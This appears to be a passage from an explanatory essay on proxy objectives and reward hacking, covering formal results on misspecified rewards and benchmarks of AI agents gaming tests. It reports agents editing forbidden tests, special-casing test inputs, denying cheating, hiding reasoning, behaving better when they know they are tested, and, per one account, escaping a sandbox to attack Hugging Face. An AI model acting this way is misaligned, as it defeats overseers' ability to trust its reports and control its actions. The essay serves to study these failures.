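In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the AI's proxy includes fewer than L of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and a constraint, such as a budget, limits how high the attributes can be together. Their first result is that if the AI's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is then at its lowest level. If one were still higher, the AI could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute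 the proxy includes, and so raise its score.

One of their examples involves diversity. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. An AI that shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the pair in the proxy will reach 5 of each, where utility is 20. This is the best possible state, but the proxy can still rise, so the AI continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then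 about 14.1, lower than before the AI started, although an evaluation halfway through would have shown an improvement.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss, which might be tolerable at this size, has no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, with each extra unit of an attribute adding less and less utility for the resources it uses. Suppose, then, that a proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but omits at least one. Optimising it eventually drives utility to or below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result does not depend on which attributes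 the designers chose or on how the AI searches.

A goal of optionality covers many things that people value, such as health and money, because they create options. It omits things that people value although they create no options or even remove some, such as a kept promise, a marriage or a night's sleep. The theorem applies however few things the goal omits. The citizens in *Optimizing for Agency?* end up sleepless for the same reason, since sleep uses up hours that the AI could turn into agency. How much people would lose depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall and how much they matter at that level, so a broad goal does help if it omits only minor things.

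### Almost any two goals can conflict

A proxy can also mention everything people care about and give it the wrong weights. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine how often a proxy that differs from the true goal in any way is safe to optimise. They compare policies, which are rules for how an agent acts in every situation, possibly with some randomness. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

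J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total rewards under the two reward functions. If no two policies fit this description, improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy and her true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 from the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9. The owner would value these policies at 1 and 1.9, so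 the proxy gives the higher reward to the policy she values less.

The theorem generalises this to the set of all policies, where two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same reward or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward depends linearly on how often it leads to each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. If, on a map, the proxy rises to the north and the true reward to the north-east, a step that is mostly west and slightly north raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists unless the two directions are the same.

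Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because those policies still leave room to move in every direction. Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that nearly any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they missed, that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on a single line. It also proves a similar impossibility for errors in an AI's model of the world, and finds no exception there for finite lists. This matters for optionality because an AI must use its model of the world to count futures that never happen.

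Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts two reward functions as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training process would ever find that pair. In their example, a dish-washing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but nobody needs to worry about that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains a positive result with a much weaker requirement. It compares only a trusted reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward, and shows that the proxy and the true reward do not rank these two in opposite orders.

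For the same reason, the theorem doesn't help us choose between proxies. It applies to both a careful measure of human power and a count of closed calls, because neither ranks every policy exactly as people would. To choose between them, we need some idea of how bad the results of optimising each would be. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including those by Manheim and Garrabrant and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, did not directly address which models would be informative about extinction-scale failures.

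### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses severity by measuring how much designers must tell an AI. In its model, the designer's true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, where an outcome can be the entire history of what the agent observes. The designer cannot write this function down, so they give the agent a proxy that also scores outcomes. The agent knows how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

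The proxy can come from code, human ratings or a written constitution, but each gives the agent a limited amount of information about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues measure this amount as mutual information, which also appears in the definition of empowerment. Here it is the number of bits one learns about the true reward by seeing the proxy. If the designer sends a fixed-length message and the agent builds the proxy from it, the message must be at least that many bits long.

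Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. The first is an uninformed policy, chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by a randomly initialised neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best that such a policy can achieve on average is called the contemporary value, because it represents the world before the AI does anything. The second is an uninformed reward function, which has nothing to do with what the designer wants. A highly capable agent maximising it would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. The best average result from this is called the primordial value, which they expect to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They place a safety threshold between the two values and count any performance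 below it as catastrophic. An outcome can therefore be catastrophic without killing anyone, if it leaves the world much worse than it was before the AI acted.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a software agent that looks after an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. A random agent would struggle to get a single change accepted. The designers could patch this failure once they saw it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

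The theorem also needs a measure of what the agent can bring about. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understood the environment could produce it, averaged over all the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Let A be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, t the safety threshold and b the baseline, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If the agent is to perform at or above the threshold, then

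information ≥ (1/A) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is roughly the number of bits needed to raise the chance of a good outcome from b to t.

With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion, the bracketed term is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.82 − 0.49, which is about 2.33 bits. Dividing that by the attainability gives about 2.3 billion bits.

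A simplified version of the proof explains the multiplication. Suppose all outcomes fall into a billion groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the proxy needs to rank a good outcome first in every group. Without guidance from the designer, the top-ranked outcome would be good about one time in a hundred. Raising that to half the time takes about 2.33 bits per group, and nothing the designer specifies about one group helps with another.

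The total is about 290 megabytes. Developers train large language models on far more text than that, but the bound counts only information about what the designer values, and most text contains little of that per page. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far higher, because an outcome in their sense may take terabytes to describe. The result depends mostly on attainability. If attainability is one in a thousand, the requirement drops to about 2,300 bits, roughly a short paragraph of text. The baseline matters much less. Lowering it a hundredfold to 0.0001 only raises the total from 2.3 to 5.6 billion bits. The bound applies to an agent that fully maximises its proxy, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably restrained agent can do better than the contemporary value with very little information.

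### Does goodness come in large groups?

The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This isn't literally true, since a future in which everyone is well is just as good if one tree has an extra leaf. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of a whole group instead of a single outcome.

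They argue that this hardly helps. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is exactly as attainable as any of its members, and the requirement is still billions of bits. But for large groups, it is at least as natural to assume that outcomes are attainable independently of one another. Suppose a group contains ten billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The agent then has about a 99.995 per cent chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3 bits.

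So the size of the requirement depends on whether value comes in broad groups or in scattered points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that value is fragile, and that a future shaped by something slightly different from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. An AI that did not understand boredom, for example, might repeat a single perfect experience forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the reasoning behind this claim in an essay. According to the argument, a slightly wrong utility function correlates with the right one within a familiar range, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space where the correlation breaks down. People should therefore expect the outcome it ranks highest to be no better than a random one. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because its defenders still have to explain when and why the correlation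 breaks down.

Carlsmith also observes that the argument has no obvious stopping point, because people differ from one another in their values too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with perfect experiences inside a machine. If small differences ruin everything, most people's ideal futures would be worthless to most other people. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do much better than that. If he is right, good futures form groups broad enough to include the ideals of many different people. Both this view and the claim that value is fragile are intuitions about human values, not measurements.

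The theorem also requires the true reward to be independent of what is attainable. Bad outcomes may be more attainable than good ones, since destroying a city is easier than building one, and designers would then have more to guard against than the theorem allows for. The opposite is also possible, because people mostly want things that someone has managed to get before, such as food, company and a safe place to live.

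### Would "maximise human options" escape the bound?

The phrase "maximise human options" has 22 characters, or 176 bits at eight bits per character, which looks hopelessly small next to 2.3 billion bits. By the logic of the theorem, it may carry even less information than those 176 bits. Its supporters chose it because it stays the same whatever people turn out to value, and a formula that would be the same for any true reward carries no information about which reward is true. Marklund and colleagues call such a formula an uninformed reward function.

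If rewards are independent across outcomes, all uninformed reward functions do equally well on average, so maximising human options would be no better than maximising the number of paper clips. This conclusion follows from the assumption that no outcome resembles any other, not from any fact about options. The assumption itself rules out the claim by supporters of optionality that very different human values agree about a large class of futures.

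The model measures information relative to what is already certain about the true reward. Suppose every set of values people might plausibly hold ranks a world of healthy people with choices to make above a world of rubble. Designers then need no bits to convey that ranking, because it holds whichever values are the true ones. A short formula could use it, and the best uninformed reward function might be quite good. This works only if the agreement extends to the outcome the formula ranks highest, and not just to ordinary cases. A plain empowerment measure doesn't meet that condition. Most people would agree that more empowerment is better among the lives people actually lead, but hardly anyone wants the world of keypads and echoes that maximises it.

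Designers could instead rely on the AI's understanding of the words. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may have a concept of "options" that excludes keypads, and the three words would then convey far more than 176 bits of information. But that information came from people's writing about what matters to them, so the proxy would still depend on learned human values, and a strong optimiser could exploit errors in the learned concept as it could in any other proxy.

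Optionality has one advantage that the theorem leaves out. When people choose among options an AI gives them, their choices supply information that the designers did not need to put into the formula. If eight billion people each choose one of four careers, their choices can carry up to 16 billion bits about what they want. The outcomes of the AI's actions then depend on what people value, so the theorem's assumption that attainability and reward are independent no longer holds, which is helpful here.

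This only works if people get to use their options and the options are worth having. Choosing usually closes off alternatives. Someone who spends her savings on a house can no longer spend them on anything else, and someone who trains as a surgeon gives up years she could have spent becoming a pianist. If an AI is scored on the options people still have open, its score falls with each such decision, so it would have a reason to delay or prevent the decision, and the missing information would then never arrive.

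## Do current AI systems exploit the proxies they are trained on?

Researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing video game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar failure in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model, a neural network that scores answers, in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers harder against a smaller model, the score it gave them kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell.

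Evaluators have since found reward hacking in most of the leading language models they have tested for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces a progression from accidents like the boat's to deliberate cheating and, in July 2026, to cyberattacks. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs by themselves. The true goal is working software, but developers often reward the agents for passing automated tests, which is a proxy objective.

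### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the instructions.

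OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks based on real software projects when one test's expected answer was wrong, but only 2.9 per cent of the short, self-contained puzzles. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. Some agents edited the tests, although the researchers had forbidden this. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and gave the answer needed to pass it.

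The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the puzzles with contradictory tests. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. Telling them to stop if a test was wrong reduced this to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. On the software tasks, stricter wording only reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving models a formal way to abandon the task and call for a human worked better, reducing GPT-5's rate to 9 per cent and o3's to 12, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, though agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

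### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

Impossible tasks may overstate how often agents cheat in normal work, because they leave no honest way to score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks they could solve honestly. The agents had to predict values from tables of data, each with an optional shortcut planted in it. In one task, the same customers or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their past results instead of finding a pattern. This shortcut raised the agent's public score but failed on a hidden set of new customers or devices.

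Two language model judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that warned agents against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62 to 38 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51 to 59 per cent.

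The agents did not seem to take these shortcuts out of ignorance. For six of the seven, at least 88 per cent of the hacked runs contained a sign of awareness, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already described models that disavowed cheating when asked about it and cheated anyway. Rogero notes that in METR's tests, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent when the instructions included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when they asked for methods the task's designer probably intended.

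Agents also look for shortcuts that do not exist. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with no internet access and every trace of the official solutions removed. Nearly every model still searched for a solution to copy, typically after getting stuck on its own attempt, and mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this habit to training environments that leaked the answers.

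### How training teaches the habit

These benchmarks test models after training has ended, so the models aren't rewarded for passing. The benchmarks can show that a model cheats, but not that training on a proxy caused it to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to testing the cause by comparing two DeepSeek models built on the same underlying network. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited a loophole in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement (trial and error for reward), did so in 13.9 per cent. This only suggests that reinforcement caused the difference, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

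OpenAI and Apollo Research studied the effect during training. By Rogero's account, they gave o3 assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then looked at what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to hack its rewards while training on coding tasks also misbehaves on unrelated ones. Rogero reports large increases in deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A follow-up in August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються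 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The most successful remedy in the 2025 study was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Cheating then counted as following instructions, and the model did not learn to disobey them. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and Rogero notes that later work has found gaps in the remedy. It also leaves the cheating in place, so developers would still need to repair the tasks.

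### Do more capable models hack more?

A reward hack requires the ability to find a loophole and the inclination to use it. More capable models are better at finding loopholes, but training can make them more or less inclined to use them. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on their impossible tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

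Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SpecBench*. They asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to a complete operating system. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The study measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. Some of the failures were plainly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But a weak model that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together also shows a gap, so the larger gaps may reflect lower ability more than a greater inclination to exploit the tests.

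The same experiment gives some direct evidence on optimisation pressure. Agents revised their programs over repeated rounds to pass more visible tests. The gap persisted despite the extra rounds, and in several settings the worst cases grew worse, which suggests that hacking was not only a sign of unfinished work. The severe gaps were also larger for longer programs, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the lines of code required, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

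Task difficulty also complicates comparisons between models. Thaman recorded no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on standard tasks, but models with rates near zero hacked more on harder versions of the tasks. A stronger model may therefore hack less on a given benchmark because it can solve more of the tasks honestly. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of problems in evaluating language models, declines for reasons like these to infer any general effect of scale, and it advises against pooling rates from different tests.

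The newest figures suggest that models differ widely in their inclination to cheat. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA reports 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, which is hard to explain by ability alone and suggests that something in how those companies train their models reduces cheating.

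Cheating also makes a model's ability harder to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Research & Development World noted that OpenAI acknowledged "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its safety report on the model.

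### Is reward hacking just a bug to patch?

Most of these failures did little damage. A program that passes its tests and then breaks may waste a few hours, and a developer who notices can fix the test. Marklund and colleagues expect catastrophe from sufficiently capable systems, but they accept that most known examples are benign and that designers can usually stop them by changing the objective. Thaman found that simple measures, such as removing agents' access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88 per cent, from about 6.5 per cent of cases to 0.8, without reducing success on the tasks. The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models could mean that developers are learning to reduce models' inclination to exploit loopholes, as well as to close the loopholes themselves.

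However, a patch works only on failures that somebody notices. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had earlier exploited an internal system for over two months, at first to pass messages and later with administrator control, and OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed. The company revoked the access, patched the weaknesses it knew about and carried on training. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after.

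Asking a model whether it cheated does not reliably reveal cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, which often discusses the exploit openly. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of cases. But Rogero warns that if developers also penalise a model for reasoning that mentions cheating, it can learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

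Another method is to plant loopholes and check which AI systems use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds loopholes to 89 realistic programming tasks so that software can detect their use. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes but doesn't cover any others.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the effect of adding one line to a task to say that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. In an existing programming task with real flaws in its scoring, the post reports, Fable 5.2 did exploit them. The results come from a few days' work and peralice calls them tentative, but they give a reason to doubt that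 the model's low score elsewhere reflects how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

METR anticipated this problem in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed so much overt misbehaviour, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. On that reasoning alone, every result would be bad news. METR's solution is deep access to a company's internal systems, since evaluators cannot tell an honest model from an evasive one by testing it just before release.

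### From test suites to broad goals

Almost all of this evidence concerns narrow scores, which leave out so much that supporters of broad goals want to avoid them. Rates of 50 or 70 per cent on coding tasks therefore do not show how often an AI scored on people's options would find a loophole.

An AI may not pursue a goal stated in plain words, even if it understands them. The agents in the BAITBENCH tests mostly showed that they could recognise an illegitimate shortcut, but took it anyway. A model could likewise understand that a room full of keypads gives people no real options, but build it because the keypads score well. Understanding would help only if training rewarded the model for acting on it.

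OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality and trained a reward model to recognise one. As Rogero recounts, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models, which picked up the fixation too. Nerdiness is a broad quality, much closer to being interesting than to passing a test, but the learned score still came to depend partly on goblins. The damage was trivial, and the problem was obvious to anyone reading the answers. A similar quirk in a learned measure of people's options would be much harder to spot.

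## What does an agent do when it is rewarded for novelty, diversity or interest?

Researchers have trained game-playing agents, simulated robots and language models to seek novelty or diversity, usually to improve exploration or get more varied answers. They didn't intend these rewards as complete goals for a powerful AI, but the results are more directly relevant to broad goals than coding tests are.

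### Curiosity and the noisy television

One way to make an agent curious is to reward it for surprise. A model predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent's reward is the size of the model's error. As the model learns, familiar places stop producing reward, so the agent has to go somewhere new.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Although the agents were never rewarded for playing well, with the better of two ways of encoding the screen they collected more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and they discovered 11 levels in Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, losing the last life restores the full wall. The agents could already predict that wall,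 so seeing it again earned them little reward, and they learned to stay alive.

Games may be a favourable case for rewarding curiosity, because their designers arrange them so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things. Burda and colleagues give this as the reason that curious agents tend to score points. In games where curiosity didn't match the scoring well, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to rally for so long that the software running the game broke down and began cycling through background colours.

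The reward also has a known loophole. If an event is truly random, even a perfect model cannot predict it, so the error never falls and the agent can keep collecting the reward forever. The usual example is a television that shows random pictures. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the room furthest from the start. Without a television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and let the agents change the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. Those agents were still rewarded for reaching the goal, and with curiosity alone they would have had no reason to stop changing channels.

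A pattern that the agent's model is too weak to learn, or that depends on something the agent cannot see, has the same effect as a truly random television.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both the original reward and the first remedy in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The remedy is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random pictures then earn the agent no reward, because it never gets better at predicting them. Researchers often call this fall in error "learning progress".

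*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards on a grid of 900 squares, half of which behave predictably while the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, agents rewarded for error had a model whose average error on the predictable half was 7.1, about what guessing would give, compared with 2.9 for agents rewarded for improvement. Rewarding improvement therefore works against plain noise, but other remedies are narrower. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a curiosity reward that would lead an agent to ignore a television flipping between a few preset images, but could leave it stuck forever in front of one that showed an endless series of new ones.

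### Skills that differ without being useful

A designer can also reward an agent for behaving in many different ways. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, did this with simulated robots. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a skill number at random and gives it to the robot. A second neural network, the discriminator, observes the robot's state and guesses the number. The robot's reward at each step is

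r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here z is the skill number, s is the state, q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number, and p is the probability of drawing that number. With six equally likely skills, a discriminator that does no better than chance gives q = 1/6, so the reward is zero. If it gives q = 1, the reward is log 6, or about 1.8 in natural logarithms. The total is closely related to empowerment, with skills in place of actions.

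A two-legged robot learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also to fall over. A one-legged robot learned to balance, hop and dive. On two standard control problems, some of the learned skills solved the problem, although solving it was not part of the reward.

A robot could reach the maximum value, log 6, by standing still in six slightly different postures, provided the discriminator could tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that distinguishable skills need not be meaningfully diverse, so they added a reward for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. Random movement hides small differences, so skills have to differ more to remain distinguishable.

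That addition makes the skills cover more states, but it doesn't favour useful ones. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in simple grid worlds, the best solution divides the squares evenly among the skills, whatever the squares contain. Falling over earns as much reward as running if it leads to different states. To get a robot to do a particular task, the researchers chose the finished skill that scored best on that task and trained it further.

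### Why drop the objective?

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search applies a similar idea to artificial evolution. A program keeps an archive of past behaviours, scores each new behaviour by its distance from the nearest ones in the archive, and breeds from the highest scorers. The score does not depend on how close a behaviour comes to solving the problem.

Lehman and Stanley think rewarding novelty helps because objectives can mislead a search. If a robot in a maze is rewarded for being close to the exit, it can walk into a dead end just behind the exit and stay there, because leaving would first take it further from the exit. A robot rewarded for reaching new places soon runs out of them in the dead end and leaves. They see the same pattern in the history of technology. The first electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the inventors of vacuum tubes were not trying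 to build computers, and a funder who paid only for progress towards computing would have rejected their work. A search that keeps whatever is new collects stepping stones whose use nobody can foresee.

This is a good argument about how to find things, and Burda and colleagues report that such searches often turn up more interesting solutions. But the argument assumes that somebody will recognise the exit when the robot reaches it. It also relies on a sensible description of behaviour. If the archive records only where the robot ends up, the robot has to explore, but if it records the exact angle of every wheel, the robot can produce endless novelty by twitching. If a powerful AI pursued novelty permanently, nobody would stop the search and keep the good results.

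### Asking a language model what is interesting

Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues argue in *OMNI* (2023) that hand-written measures of novelty, diversity and exploration often lead to output that fits the measure but misses its purpose. They also criticise learning progress as a measure, because an agent can keep improving at things that aren't worth learning. Their example is an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations.

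OMNI instead uses a language model to predict what people would find interesting. The main test used a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 15 interesting tasks, such as making a pickaxe. The researchers added 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. One group of agents practised tasks at random. A second practised whichever tasks showed the most learning progress. A third also used learning progress, but the tasks that GPT-3 judged boring were a thousand times less likely to come up.

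The random group learned 3 of the interesting tasks, the learning-progress group learned 9, and the OMNI group learned 14. Learning progress steered agents away from the impossible tasks but also led them to practise many of the boring variations. GPT-3's choices worked almost as well as a list of correct answers, and OMNI also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones.

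These experiments did not test whether GPT-3's judgement would hold up under strong optimisation. The agents earned reward for completing tasks, and GPT-3 only decided which tasks they practised, so an agent gained nothing by making a dull task look interesting. If designers rewarded an agent for the judge's approval, the agent would have a reason to look for things that the judge overrates, as ChatGPT did with goblins. It could then exploit flaws in a learned idea of interest instead of flaws in a formula. OMNI mostly avoids this problem by keeping the judge out of the reward.

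In another experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. An error in that code would be an ordinary loophole. A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check that compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive, partly because a model cannot read the whole archive at once. This should catch more near-duplicates, but a task in a blind spot shared by the task-writing and task-checking models would still get through.

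### Rewarding language models for variety

Training language models for quality tends to make them repetitive. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, asked a model trained this way 100 times to recommend a city to visit, and it chose Tokyo 97 times. When they added a reward for diversity, measured by the average distance between the meanings of the answers, the model recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times out of 100, because two clusters far apart have a high average distance. With a better measure, based on the volume that the answers span, the model recommended 11 cities, but three of them made up 86 of the 100 answers.

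On school mathematics problems, the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity. It learned the cruder trick of solving the problem and then adding something irrelevant. After working out how many coins Gretchen had, for example, it went on to a multiple-choice question about powers of five. The researchers then reduced the diversity reward for answers that had little to do with the question, but the model still added padding. It solved a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks and followed it with an invented one about Bobby's dog. The padding stopped only when the researchers replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that judged the whole response.

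In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for four-word sequences that appeared in none of its other answers to the same problem. On competition mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or musing about how hard the problem was. It solved 22.5 per cent of problems on the first try, against 23.4 per cent for a model trained with no diversity reward. When the researchers instead measured diversity with a classifier trained to recognise answers that are equivalent in meaning, the figure rose to 26.9 per cent. The right diversity reward can therefore improve quality, apparently because the model explores more approaches during training.

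Models that write fiction can take similar shortcuts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a model rewarded for varying its named entities, such as characters and places. Its stories contained more than twice as many named entities as the baseline model's. The researchers also tried a version with a penalty for departing from the baseline number of entities.

Most remedies bring quality back into the reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has a model answer each question in six numbered roles, and rewards each answer for its distance from the closest of the other five, much as novelty search does. An answer earns this reward only if a separate model rates its quality above a threshold, which depends on how well the original model answered the same question. Further penalties discourage excessive length, changes of language and odd formatting. When asked 100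 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose, from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent. A version trained on diversity alone had the highest diversity scores, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in different roles.

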